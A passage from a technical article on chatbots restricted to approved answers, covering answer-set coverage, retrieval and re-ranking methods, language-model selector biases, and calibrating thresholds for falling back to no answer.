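|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' list | 99 | 73 (74%) | 18 | 1 | 7 |
| Students' cards | 746 | 366 (49%) | 348 | 5 | 27 |
| Conversations with the recordings | 1,294 | 756 (58%) | 376 | 21 | 141 |

Artstein and colleagues reported coverage as "at least 58%" because a technical error had left some utterances unchecked. Among the conversational utterances the annotators checked, coverage was 66%. Coverage was lower for the students' cards, although the cards had helped to shape the interview. Part of the difference may be that conversations include greetings and thanks, which are easy to answer.

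The team treated a gap as important if more than one person had asked about it, and used their judgement if only one had. They left very specific follow-up questions to the fallback, since nobody could record a reply to every possible follow-up. Many of the missing answers concerned Gutter's present life, his work and his children, which visitors cared about more than the planners had expected. Two more days of filming in August added 597 clips. A child asked the naive questions so that Gutter would answer them sincerely.

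That winter, people talked to an early automated version, and annotators went through 1,667 of their utterances to find the best clip for each. On the worst of the three days, about 5% of utterances had no direct answer in either set of recordings, so the reported coverage is 95%. Coverage was 97 or 98% on the other two days.

Annotators had a slightly different task this time, choosing the best clip to train the selector, so more generous judging could explain some of the rise from 58%. It probably doesn't explain much, because clips from the first filming were the best reply to 65% of the new utterances, close to the 66% from the summer, and the second filming supplied most of the rest.

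A set of 2,000 answers may not reach 95% coverage on other subjects. The participants knew the topic was one man's life, and most began by watching a five-minute clip in which he told his story. People also matched the answers to the questions, both during the summer conversations and in the later count. The 95% figure is therefore an upper limit for any software that chooses among these clips, and the automatic selector later built on them fell well short of it.

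### The long tail

A few questions come up often, and many come up only once. In the summer test, the operators played 551 different clips a total of 1,711 times (the log includes some test plays and lacks one day). The 25 most popular clips accounted for 24% of the plays, while the 347 clips played only once or twice (238 once, 109 twice) accounted for 27%.

A team that stopped after the popular questions would therefore have left most of the conversation unanswered. But each additional answer helps less. The top 25 clips served an average of about 16 utterances each, while the least-used clips served only one each and may have taken as much work to film and check.

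The number of items that appear only once also gives a rough idea of what is still to come. In the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, the chance that the next item will be a new one is the number of items seen exactly once, $n_1$, divided by the number of observations, $N$. For the clips this gives

$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{238}{1711} \approx 0.14,$$

so about one play in seven would still have been of a clip that the operators had not used before. The estimate assumes that the observations are independent, and they weren't quite, because people ask follow-up questions and operators have favourites. It is still a useful guide to when to stop collecting questions. Suppose that a pharmacy has sorted 5,000 logged questions into groups and 400 of the groups contain only one question. Roughly 8% of the next questions will then be ones it has never seen.

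Some of those questions will matter. Gutter says in his recordings that he was born in Łódź, and about two weeks after the summer test, two visitors to a demonstration separately asked where in Poland that was. This was an important question by the team's rule, but none of the 120 or so participants had asked it.

The team also could not easily have picked out the useful clips in advance. After matching 4,081 utterances to their best replies, annotators had used 701 of the roughly 2,000 clips. Some of the others were duplicates and retakes, but many presumably answered questions that nobody had asked yet.

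### Coverage in working systems

Rosa is much smaller. It began with 67 answers and 500 example questions, and in early tests it gave a fallback response to 43% of people's questions. After two years of work it had 144 answers and 2,257 example questions. The average number of example questions per answer had risen from about 7 to about 16, so much of the effort went into recognising different ways of asking for the same thing.

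Siglen, Vetti and colleagues report in *Evaluation of the Rosa Chatbot Providing Genetic Information to Patients at Risk* (2023) that the fallback rate was 9.7% when healthy people at risk of these cancers used the finished version. Rosa's coverage looks close to that of the Gutter recordings only because this rate includes clicks on suggestions such as "read more", which always led to the right answer. Clicks made up 724 of the 884 inputs. People typed the other 160 questions themselves, and Rosa had no answer for 85 of them, or 53%. An operator measuring how well a set of answers covers users' questions should exclude these clicks.

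Coverage also depends on who is asking. The team next offered Rosa to 335 patients in western Norway who were newly diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer. Siglen, Vetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*, counted 1,140 questions, 152 fallbacks (13.3%) and 74 wrong answers. The share of correct answers fell from 88.7% among the healthy users to 80.1%. The researchers attribute this to the patients asking about prognosis, treatment and surgery, when the approved answers were written about genetic testing. The patients may also have typed more and clicked less, which would lower the score even if the topics had stayed the same. In either case, an operator who offers an existing set of answers to a new group should measure its coverage again.

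A fallback can occur because the set has no suitable answer or because the selector failed to pick one that was there. To count how many fallbacks have each cause, someone has to read the questions that led to fallbacks and search the set by hand, as Artstein and colleagues' annotators did.

Banks publish figures that are harder to interpret. Erica, the assistant in Bank of America's app, draws on more than 700 responses, and the bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) claims that over 98% of users find the information they need. The bank doesn't explain how it calculated this. In American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, an executive says that a version for corporate clients handles about 43% of enquiries without passing them to a person. The two figures cover different customers and outcomes, so they don't contradict each other. But the 43% may include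 customers who gave up without asking for a person, and neither figure measures how many questions had a fitting answer.

### Owners and expiry dates

An approved answer can become false even if nobody edits it, for example when a manufacturer changes its advice about missed doses. A fingerprint check would not detect the error because the stored text still matches what the reviewers approved, so only someone who follows the subject will notice it.

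Each answer therefore needs a named owner, who should have direct knowledge of the facts. *A Chatbot to Meet Parents' Information Needs* describes a scripted chatbot that explains newborn screening results in the United States. Each state's follow-up team can update the content and adapt it to its own programme. A central office would have to track every state's programme to make the same changes.

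Keeping approved answers up to date can take a lot of staff time. Bank of America has updated Erica more than 75,000 times since 2018, nearly 30 times a day, though many of those updates may have changed how it recognises questions and not what it replies. Ask Merrill, a related tool for the bank's financial advisers, has about 10,000 answers, which staff refresh at least once a year. At ten minutes per answer, a yearly review of that many would take one person about 1,700 hours, or a full working year. The bank is testing a generative model that drafts answers from long policy documents, with a person approving the content. This still limits users to approved answers, provided that the reviewer checks each draft against the policy and approves it before users see it.

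Counting how often people ask each question can help set priorities. In *Triggered urn models for frequently asked questions (FAQ)* (2026), the maintainers keep such counts so they can move popular questions up the page or research better answers to them. But review dates shouldn't depend on popularity alone, because an answer about overdoses may come up only twice a year and still need a check every month.

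Makers of witness recordings can't update the answers. The USC Shoah Foundation, which runs the programme that includes Gutter's recordings, asks each witness about 1,000 questions and does not edit the replies afterwards. Its staff read the logs and link questions to better clips where they can. Over 80 groups tested the German National Library's interviews to train the matching, but nobody altered or extended the answers (*How were the interactive interviews created?*). A similar project at a Munich university considered filling gaps with synthetic replies but decided against it, partly to protect the credibility of the testimony (Kolb, *Evaluation of the Interaction with a Digital 3D Testimony*). Later visitors will therefore have to treat Gutter's answer about where he lives as one he gave in 2014.

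A pharmacy can't ask its customers to make that allowance, so its answers need expiry dates that the software enforces. Keeping an expired answer in the search, and having the display show the fallback whenever the selector picks it, is safer than deleting it. If the answer is deleted, the selector may choose the next best one. For example, if the pharmacy deleted its answer about alcohol and had a threshold of 0.50, the question about drinking would get "Swallow the tablet whole with a glass of water." Keeping the entry also lets the owner see in the log how many people are waiting for a new answer.

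## Matching a question to an approved answer

Good coverage helps users only if the selector finds the answer that fits the question. The Gutter system did so for just under two thirds of its test questions. A selector can count the words that a question and an answer share, compare numerical summaries of their meanings, or have a model read the two texts together. These methods differ in speed and in the mistakes they make.

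### Counting shared words

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, gives an answer credit for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more than common ones. Repeating a word earns less each time, and a long answer earns less per word, since it is more likely to contain any given word by chance. The score is

$$\text{BM25}(q,a)=\sum_{w \in q} \ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|a|/L\right)},$$

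where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_w$ the number of answers that contain the word $w$, $f_w$ the number of times $w$ occurs in this answer, $|a|$ the answer's length in words and $L$ the average length. The settings $k_1$ and $b$ are often 1.2 and 0.75.

Suppose a user asks the pharmacy, "Can I have wine with these tablets?" Three of the five approved answers contain "tablets", so that word has a weight of $\ln(1 + 2.5/3.5) \approx 0.54$. Only one contains "can", so that word has a weight of 1.39. None contains "wine", so the most important word in the question adds nothing to any score. The answer about drowsiness shares "can", "these" and "tablets" with the question and ranks first with a score of 2.58. The answer about alcohol scores 1.57 and ranks third, just behind "Swallow the tablet whole with a glass of water", which shares only the word "with".

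Many search engines ignore very common words. Ignoring them here would put the alcohol answer first, but only because it is the shortest of the three that mention tablets. The formula does not connect "wine" with "alcohol". BM25 works much better when the exact word matters, as with a product code or the name of a medicine.

### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can bridge the gap between "wine" and "alcohol". Before launch, a model computes an embedding for every approved answer and the program stores them. When a question arrives, the same model computes an embedding $u$ for it, and the program compares $u$ with each stored embedding $v$ by *cosine similarity*:

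$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each text had only two numbers, a question at (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.99 to an answer at (2, 1) and 0.60 to an answer at (1, 3). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model runs once per question, however many answers there are, and the rest is quick arithmetic.

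In 2025 Orion Weller and colleagues proved that, with embeddings of a given length, some sets of answers can never be the top results together, whatever the question. This doesn't matter for a system that shows one answer, because even two numbers per text are enough for any answer to rank first. If 2,000 answers are at different points on a circle, a question at the same point as one of them has a similarity of 1 to that answer and less to all the others.

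If the system has to return two answers, a circle can't produce most pairs, because the top two are always neighbours and only 2,000 of the 1,999,000 possible pairs are. Longer embeddings allow many more pairs. Even for a single answer, the argument shows only that suitable embeddings exist, and a trained model can still put a question closest to the wrong answer.

### Reading the question and the answer together

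An embedding model reduces each text to a list of numbers without seeing the other text. A *cross-encoder* takes the question and the answer as one input and returns a score for the pair. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval*, describe one built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The program joins the two texts with a marker between them. In each of the model's layers, every token can draw on every other token in both texts, so "wine" in the question can affect how the model represents "alcohol" in the answer. A small final network turns the result, a list of numbers $h(q,a)$, into a score. In its simplest form this is

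$$s(q,a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(q,a)+c)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Developers train a cross-encoder on question-answer pairs marked right or wrong. Sakata, Shibata and colleagues (2019), in *FAQ Retrieval using Query-Question Similarity and BERT-Based Query-Answer Relevance*, took about 20,000 pairs from the FAQ (frequently asked questions) pages of 21 Japanese local governments. For each right answer, they added 24 randomly chosen wrong ones. This needs no human labelling, but a random wrong answer is usually about a different topic, so the model can learn to recognise little more than the topic. As Fan and colleagues point out, an answer has to address the question correctly as well as share its topic. Wrong answers on the same topic would probably train the model better.

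A cross-encoder is slow because it has to run once for every pair. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one over 55,502 pairs in 366 seconds on one graphics card, or about 150 pairs a second. At that rate, scoring 20 answers takes about an eighth of a second and scoring 2,000 takes 13 seconds, which is too long for a chat.

### A fast search and then a slower check

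The usual solution is to run the fast method on the whole set, then the slow one on the few best results. Here are both stages for the question about wine. The BM25 scores come from the formula above, and the cross-encoder's scores are invented.

| Approved answer | BM25 | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3. These tablets can make you drowsy… | 2.58 | 0.06 |
| 2. Swallow the tablet whole with a glass of water. | 1.59 | 0.11 |
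| 1. Do not drink alcohol while you are taking these tablets. | 1.57 | 0.93 |
| 5. Keep the tablets below 25 °C… | 0.54 | not scored |
| 4. If you miss a dose… | 0.00 | not scored |

With a shortlist of three, the cross-encoder picks the answer about alcohol, which scores above the pharmacy's threshold of 0.70. With a shortlist of two, that answer is left out, the best score is 0.11, and the user gets the fallback even though the approved set contains the answer she needs. The second stage can't recover an answer that the first stage dropped, so developers should measure how often the right answer reaches the shortlist as well as how often the system picks it.

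Bian and colleagues' collection had 2,081 passages, about as many as the Gutter system has recordings. For each question, they looked at two nearly identical passages, only one of which was right. Their first stage combined BM25 with two kinds of embedding and put both passages in the top 20 for 96% of the questions. They also tried shorter lists on a smaller sample, with a language model as the second stage. The model preferred the right passage for 280 of 371 questions with a shortlist of 20, and for 274 with a shortlist of three.

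### Comparing with stored questions or stored answers

An entry in an approved set usually has a question and an answer, and the selector can compare the user's words with either. Stored questions look more like what users type than answers do. If the alcohol entry included the question "Can I drink beer or wine with this medicine?", BM25 would find the word "wine" in it. But nobody can store every wording, and an answer may contain facts that its stored question doesn't mention.

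In early studies, searching stored questions seems to work much better than searching stored answers. In *DoQA*, Campos, Otegi and colleagues (2020) used a standard search engine to search posts from a cooking forum. The engine ranked the right post first 94% of the time when it searched the posted questions, and 54% when it searched the answers (a measure called *precision at one*). However, the crowdworkers who supplied the test questions had seen the post's topic and usually made only minor edits to its title. The engine was often matching nearly identical text, so the 94% is weak evidence of how well it would work with real users.

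Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *COUGH*, made the task harder. They collected 15,919 FAQ entries about COVID-19 from 55 websites, including the World Health Organization's. Crowdworkers rephrased a sample of the stored questions, with encouragement to change the grammar and not just swap words, which produced 1,236 test questions. Four search methods then each proposed ten entries for every question, and at least three people rated each proposal from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (matched). An entry counted as correct if its average rating was at least 3. They left out the 35 questions for which no entry was correct. These were the shares of questions with a correct entry in first place:

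| Compared with the user's question | BM25 | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stored question | 60.4% | 63.8% |
| Stored answer | 33.4% | 13.5% |
| Both, as one text | 56.9% | not tested |

Training BERT on the collection's own question–answer pairs raised its result for matching answers from 13.5% to 52.0%. Adding a cross-encoder to re-rank the ten best answers added only 0.1 points, so a second stage doesn't always help. The best method reached 69.7% by averaging three scores, two from stored questions and one from stored answers. Without the answer score, it reached 65.4%. Answers in COUGH average over 110 words and often contain material that has little to do with the question. Short approved answers on a single subject should be easier to match.

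The test questions in COUGH were still rewordings of stored ones, which favours matching against stored questions. Sakata and colleagues instead asked crowdworkers to write questions to the Japanese city of Amagasaki, whose website had 1,786 FAQ entries. They compared these with the stored questions using a search engine based on BM25, and with the stored answers using their BERT cross-encoder. The two methods scored almost the same, at 50.4% and 50.9%. They differed in more than the text they searched, and the search engine did worse when it searched the answers, but the result shows that a trained model can make the answers about as useful as the stored questions.

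Combining the two methods raised the result to 61.2%. Their program takes the ten entries with the highest cross-encoder scores. Any whose stored question is very similar to the user's go to the top, in order of similarity. It ranks the rest by

$$10 \times \text{similarity to the stored question} + \text{relevance of the stored answer}.$$

The methods are combined in this order because the search engine was nearly always right when it gave a high score, while the cross-encoder's scores were less reliable. When someone asked about a consultation desk for workplace harassment, the search engine returned an entry on career counselling because the wording was similar, but the cross-encoder found one on legal advice about problems at work. For "Where should I renew my license?", the search engine returned an entry on licences for medical staff and the cross-encoder returned one on bus tickets.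 Only the combination ranked an entry on driving licences first. None of the methods found the right entry for a question about a room for practising an instrument, because that entry was about a youth centre and mentioned its music room only in the answer.

The 61.2% overstates how often a system that shows approved answers would select the right one. Sakata and colleagues counted an entry as correct if it was on the same topic as the question, even if it contained no relevant information. They also removed 206 of the 990 questions they had collected because they could find no relevant entry for them.

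The models in these three studies are now old, but developers still combine the two comparisons. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications*, published in 2026, describes an admissions chatbot that stores embeddings of both the question and the answer of each FAQ entry. It ranks an entry higher when the stored question closely resembles the user's.

### Language models as selectors

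A large language model can also perform the second stage, either by returning the identifier of the best answer on the shortlist or by grading the answers one at a time. Bian and colleagues used grades from 0 to 4, where 0 meant that the passage was unrelated, 1 meant that it contradicted a condition in the question, and 4 meant that it explicitly satisfied every condition.

Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem (2025), in *MAFA*, tried a more elaborate arrangement at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One language model first analyses the customer's message and adds related terms. Four others, which the paper calls agents, then each propose up to five FAQ entries with scores and reasons. Two are given only the stored questions and two also get the answers, and one in each pair gets a shortlist from an embedding search. Each agent's prompt contains different worked examples, so that they are less likely to make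 the same mistakes. A final model, the judge, reads all the proposals and reranks them. Each message therefore needs at least six calls to a language model.

They tested it on 839 real messages from customers, with 533 FAQ entries to choose from.

| Method | Right entry first | Right entry in top five |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| Embeddings | 18.5% | 46.5% |
| Best single agent | 27.0% | 73.0% |
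| MAFA | 35.5% | 86.5% |

The 14-point gain over a single agent reported in the paper's summary is measured against the weakest of the four agents. The gain over the best agent is 8.5 points. Without the judge, the result fell to 27.5%, hardly better than the best agent alone, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the judge review the proposals.

If these figures are right, a system that showed customers only the top entry would be wrong almost two thirds of the time, while a list of five would usually include the right one. The average message was 4.3 words long, and many were presumably too vague to have a single right answer. On a public set of financial questions, MAFA ranked the right entry first 61.2% of the time.

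The bank results need some caution, because they don't fit together. The paper also reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.790. This measure gives a message 1 point if the right entry comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, and then averages the points. MAFA had the right entry first for 35.5% of messages and in the top three for 42.5%. Even if every other right entry had the best position these figures allow, the average could be at most

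$$0.355 + \frac{0.070}{2} + \frac{0.440}{4} + \frac{0.135}{6} \approx 0.52.$$

Either the measures used different definitions of a correct entry or some of the numbers are wrong. The methods rank in the same order on every measure, so their ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages.

*MACA* (2026) puts a scoring formula in a language model's prompt. The model estimates how well an FAQ entry covers the question, and how closely the two agree in purpose, topic, subtopic and the things they mention. Coverage makes up 65% of the score and agreement the other 35%. The prompt also includes an instruction to mark an entry as less relevant if the topic matches but the main thing it is about differs. This instruction suits a set like Rosa's, where the answers about BRCA1 and BRCA2 are easy to confuse.

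### The order and number of the options

A language model that picks from a list may be influenced by an answer's position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice exam questions with four options. They put the right option in position A for every question, then in position B, and so on, and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap reached 57 points when the prompt included worked examples. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese.

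Reasoning before answering usually reduced the gap. DeepSeek-V4's gap in English was 8.1 points when it answered immediately and 1.5 points when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer had almost no gap. A selector that may return only an identifier has no room to reason, but the developer can add a reasoning field to the permitted output, provided that the display never shows it.

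The effect also occurs in models that don't write text. *Maya a1* (2026) reports a test in which the program rotated the order of three to five options. A language model with 31 billion parameters changed its choice on at most 2.4% of the items, while a small classifier that read all the options together changed its choice on up to 31.7%.

Long lists cause problems beyond the effect of option order. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the right diagnosis from lists of different lengths. GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Smaller open models did far worse and increasingly chose options near the top as the lists grew. With 160 options, one of these models made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text did not cause a similar fall in accuracy, so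 the problem seems to be comparing many options, not simply reading a long prompt.

An operator with 2,000 approved answers should therefore not paste them all into a prompt, even if they fit. Lin and colleagues found two ways to improve accuracy when the list has to be long. The program can split the list into small groups, have the model pick the best option from each, and then have it choose among those picks. Or it can shuffle the list several times, have the model choose each time, and combine the choices. Each method raised a small model's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options, but required more calls to the model.

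Shuffling is also an easy way to test a selector that is already in use. The developer runs the same questions with the options in different orders and counts how many choices change. But a selector whose choices rarely change isn't necessarily accurate. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that averaging over two orders makes choices more stable partly because the model settles on the same wrong option.

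Grading each answer separately eliminates the effect of order, because the model never sees the other options. But two answers can get the same grade, and then the tie must be broken another way. In Bian and colleagues' test, the right passage and its near-copy tied on 27% of the questions, and these ties accounted for 61% of the remaining errors.

### Negation

"What can I eat with these tablets?" and "What can't I eat with these tablets?" differ by one letter and an apostrophe but need different answers. But "Can I drive?" and "Can't I drive?" need the same answer, so a program can't tell whether two questions match just by checking for a negative.

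NevIR, a test published in 2023, measures how well search methods deal with negation. Each item has two passages that are almost identical except that one negates something, and two questions, one for each passage. A method gets credit only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. A method that ignores negation will do worse than guessing, because it ranks the same passage first for both questions and so never gets both right.

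van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, ran the test on a wide range of methods.

| Method | Both questions right |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25) | 2.0% |
| Guessing | 25% |
| OpenAI's larger embedding model | 22.6% |
| Best embedding model | 39.0% |
| Best cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| Best language model (o3-mini), ranking a list | 77.3% |
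| People | 100% |

The results follow from how each method handles negation. One "not" among a hundred words barely changes a shared-word count, and an embedding tends to lose it when the model compresses the passage. A cross-encoder or a language model can compare the negated phrase directly with the question.

Extra training on negation raised an embedding model's score to about 50% and a cross-encoder's to over 70%, but both became worse at ordinary searches unless the developers stopped the training at a point that balanced negation against ordinary search. Most models trained on negated passages also did no better on questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

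Bian and colleagues used the same test to measure what a second stage adds. Their first stage got both questions right for only 10.8% of the pairs. Re-ranking the top 20 with a cross-encoder raised this to 43.4%, and grading them with Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open language model, raised it to 59.0%. Most of the tied grades were 4s, the highest grade, which meant that two passages with opposite meanings were both graded as fully answering the question. A threshold wouldn't catch such an error. Some of the errors may come from flaws in the test, because when a person reviewed 76 of the questions, 19 seemed to fit both passages equally well.

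The people who write an approved set can avoid such near-identical pairs by merging them, as with Rosa's two genes. If one answer lists both the foods that are safe with the tablets and the foods to avoid, a selector that misses the "can't" still shows the user what she needs.

### Numbers, double questions, missing context and other languages

Small differences in numbers and dates can change which answer is right. BM25 treats "2024" and "2025" as two different words, and embeddings of sentences that contain them may be almost identical. A customer who asks about the fees for 2025 could get the 2024 answer with a very high score. Ordinary code handles this better. If an entry applies only to a particular year, dose or product model, the program can store that value separately and exclude the entry when the question names a different one. But a number in the question doesn't always have to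 match one in the answer. Someone who asks whether the tablets will survive at 28 °C needs the answer that says to keep them below 25 °C.

A message can contain two questions. If a user asks, "Can I drink with these, and are they safe while breastfeeding?", the pharmacy's system will probably show only the answer about alcohol. The user might take the lack of an answer about breastfeeding as reassurance. Hegazy and colleagues leave such messages to future work. One remedy is to have a language model split the message and then run the selector on each part. The user would then see the alcohol answer for the first part and the fallback for the second. The model's text goes only to the selector, so the user still sees only approved text.

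Follow-up questions often make no sense on their own. In one of the dialogues collected by Campos and colleagues, a user asks about storing onions, then later says she will be chopping four to six of them for a large crowd and asks, "do you still think that will be okay?" A search using only those last words would not find the right post. For their retrieval test, Campos and colleagues searched with only the first question of each dialogue and kept the same results for the rest, which works as long as the user stays on one topic. A language model can instead rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before the search. It may guess wrongly what "that" refers to, so developers should check a sample of the rewritten questions against the full conversations.

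Selectors may also be less accurate in some languages than in others, as GPT-5.2's results in Chinese suggest. Zhang and colleagues had 6,768 entries in 18 languages other than English but could not afford to have people judge them, so the COUGH results cover English only. An operator who serves users in several languages has to test the selector in each one. The selector can match a Spanish question to an English entry through a translation or an embedding model that covers both languages, because users don't see the intermediate text. But if the system translates the answer automatically, the user reads a text that nobody has approved, so the operator needs an approved Spanish version of every answer, stored under the same identifier.

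## Deciding when to give no answer

A selector that always shows the best match will show an approved answer even when the question has nothing to do with the approved set, because a ranking always has a top entry.

Many classifiers make this hard to notice because they convert their scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a question fits none of the answers, and the two closest get raw scores of −3 and −6. The usual conversion, *softmax*, raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. If we ignore the other answers, whose scores are lower still, the better of the two gets

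$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-6}} \approx 0.95.$$

The answer's near-100% share only means that the other answer scored even lower. If the developers add a "none of these" option with a fixed score of 0, that option gets 95% and the answer's share drops to 5%.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

When the approved set contains a fitting answer, the system can show it (a *right answer*), show a different one (a wrong selection) or use the fallback (a *needless refusal*). When the set contains none, the system can only make a wrong selection or use the fallback (a *proper refusal*).

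Raising the threshold reduces wrong selections and increases both kinds of refusal. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 questions have a fitting answer.

| Outcome | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 680 | 570 |
| Wrong selection, although a fitting answer existed | 80 | 25 |
| Wrong selection, no fitting answer existed | 90 | 25 |
| Needless refusal | 40 | 205 |
| Proper refusal | 110 | 175 |

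With the low threshold, the system shows 850 answers, of which 170 (20%) are wrong, and declines 150 questions. With the high threshold, it shows 620 answers, of which 50 (8%) are wrong, and declines 380.

Which is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let a refusal cost 1, a wrong answer $c$ and a right answer nothing. The low threshold costs $150 + 170c$ and the high one $380 + 50c$, so the high threshold is better when

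$$120c > 230, \quad \text{that is, when } c > 1.9 \text{ or so.}$$

For questions about a shop's opening hours, $c$ might be below 2. A pharmacist would probably set it far higher for questions about doses. $c$ can also differ between answers in the same set, and each answer can then have its own threshold.

This calculation penalizes every refusal, because the user leaves without an answer whether or not the refusal was proper. An operator might prefer to count proper refusals as successes and penalize only the needless ones. The total penalty is then $40 + 170c$ for the low threshold and $205 + 50c$ for the high threshold, so the high threshold is better once $c$ exceeds about 1.4.

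### Turning scores into probabilities

The same costs give a rule for a single question. If the top answer has a probability $p$ of fitting, showing it costs $(1-p)c$ on average and refusing costs 1. The system should therefore show it when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{c}.$$

If a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal, answering is better than refusing only when the answer has a probability above 0.5 of being right. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the probability must be above 0.95. In the example, the higher threshold replaces 230 answers with refusals, and 110 of those answers (48%) were right. The two thresholds are therefore equally good when a wrong answer is just under twice as bad as a refusal.

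The rule works only if $p$ is a real probability, and a selector's raw scores usually aren't. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers turn out to be right, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 fit their questions. To calibrate a selector, developers collect a few hundred questions, have people mark whether the top answer fits each one, and fit a curve that converts the raw score $z$ into a probability:

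$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}}.$$

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measured how much calibration helps. A language model, Qwen3-14B, answered 2,000 trivia questions, and a program decided whether to show each answer by comparing a score with a threshold. The score came from the model's own judgement of whether the answer was true. The model wrote its answers instead of choosing from an approved list, but the program faced the same decision as a selector with a threshold. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the program showed answers to 71% of the questions before calibration, and 36% of those answers were wrong. After calibration on 500 other questions, it showed answers to 20%, and 23% of those were wrong.

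Calibration did not make the scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It only put the threshold in a more sensible place. To improve the scores themselves, Terven and colleagues trained a separate scorer on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The program then showed answers to 31% of the questions, and the share of wrong ones fell to 14.5%. (Their automatic marking was strict. When a person reviewed 150 of the replies, 40 that it had marked wrong were right, but correcting these barely changed the comparison.)

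Changing the threshold cannot fix every error. *EverydayGPT* (2026) describes a system that refuses to answer when the nearest passage is too far from the question. For "Who invented backpropagation?", it retrieved an unrelated passage at a distance of 1.48, just inside the cutoff. For "Define cross-entropy", the nearest passage was at 1.52, just outside the cutoff, so the system refused needlessly. Any cutoff loose enough to accept the second question would also accept the first, so only better scores could fix both errors.

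### Setting the threshold on real questions

The share of wrong answers depends on what people ask as well as on the software. In the example, 200 of the 1,000 questions had no fitting answer. If 400 had none and the system treated each kind of question as before, the share of wrong answers would rise from 20% to 32% with the low threshold and from 8% to 14% with the high one. Staff who write test questions mostly write ones that the approved set can answer, so a threshold chosen on those questions will probably be too low for real users.

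Calibration can also fail when the questions change. Terven and colleagues applied their trained scorer, without recalibrating it, to 500 questions from another collection, NQ-Open. The program showed answers to fewer than 10% of them, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Under their scoring rule, the program would have done better by refusing every question.

Changing the approved answers or the embedding model also calls for a new check. A new answer can match questions that used to go to an older one. A new embedding model can shift every score, so that 0.70 no longer indicates the same degree of similarity. An operator can keep a few hundred recent questions, including some that the system should decline, mark the right outcome for each, and run them again after every change.

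Breaking results down by topic can reveal failures that an overall average would hide. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) reports on a system that pulls clauses out of contracts. The system returned text for 45% of the 2,938 questions that had no answer in the contract. On six topics it never declined to answer. For example, it returned text for all 95 contracts that had no non-disparagement clause. The study gives three of these topics as examples, and all three had been left on the lowest available cutoff.

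### The 2015 test of the Gutter recordings

The most detailed test of a selector with recorded answers is now more than ten years old. Traum and colleagues tested one with 400 visitors' questions and 1,726 recordings of Pinchas Gutter. Rating every combination would have taken 690,400 judgements, so they ran several versions of the selector and rated only the 3,737 pairs that any version had proposed, on a scale from 1 to 4. A recording rated 3 counted as fitting, even though it might answer only indirectly or include irrelevant material.

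They then worked out the errors at every possible threshold, because a selector that refuses more makes fewer errors even if it is no better at matching. Raising refusals from 20% to 30% reduced errors by 4 or 5 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, this is worthwhile if a wrong recording is at least 2 to 2.5 times as bad as a refusal.

The selector was first trained only on examples from the filmed interviews. Adding real users' questions to the training examples cut its errors by about a third, and errors were still falling when the team ran out of examples.

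Every test question had a fitting recording, so every refusal was unnecessary, and the results don't measure how well the system recognises a question that none of its recordings answer. This matters more for a chatbot such as Rosa, which had no answer for half of the questions people typed, than for Gutter, whose recordings covered about 95% of what visitors said.

### Recognising questions outside the set

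Researchers on customer-service software call these questions *out of scope*. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a test with 22,500 messages that each express one of 150 *intents*, such as checking a bank balance, and 1,200 that express none of them. The out-of-scope messages, such as "how are my sports teams doing", are similar in style to the others, which makes them harder to spot than random text.

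Larson and colleagues compared a threshold with a classifier trained on a 151st class, "out of scope". The best classifier, a version of BERT, classified 97% of in-scope messages correctly. It rejected only 40% of out-of-scope messages when trained on 100 out-of-scope examples, and 59% when trained on 250. A threshold rejected 52% and needed no such examples. No method rejected more than 66%. But thresholds were erratic. When the team halved the number of training messages for each intent, the share of out-of-scope messages rejected by the threshold on Rasa, an open-source tool for building chatbots, fell from 31% to 1%.

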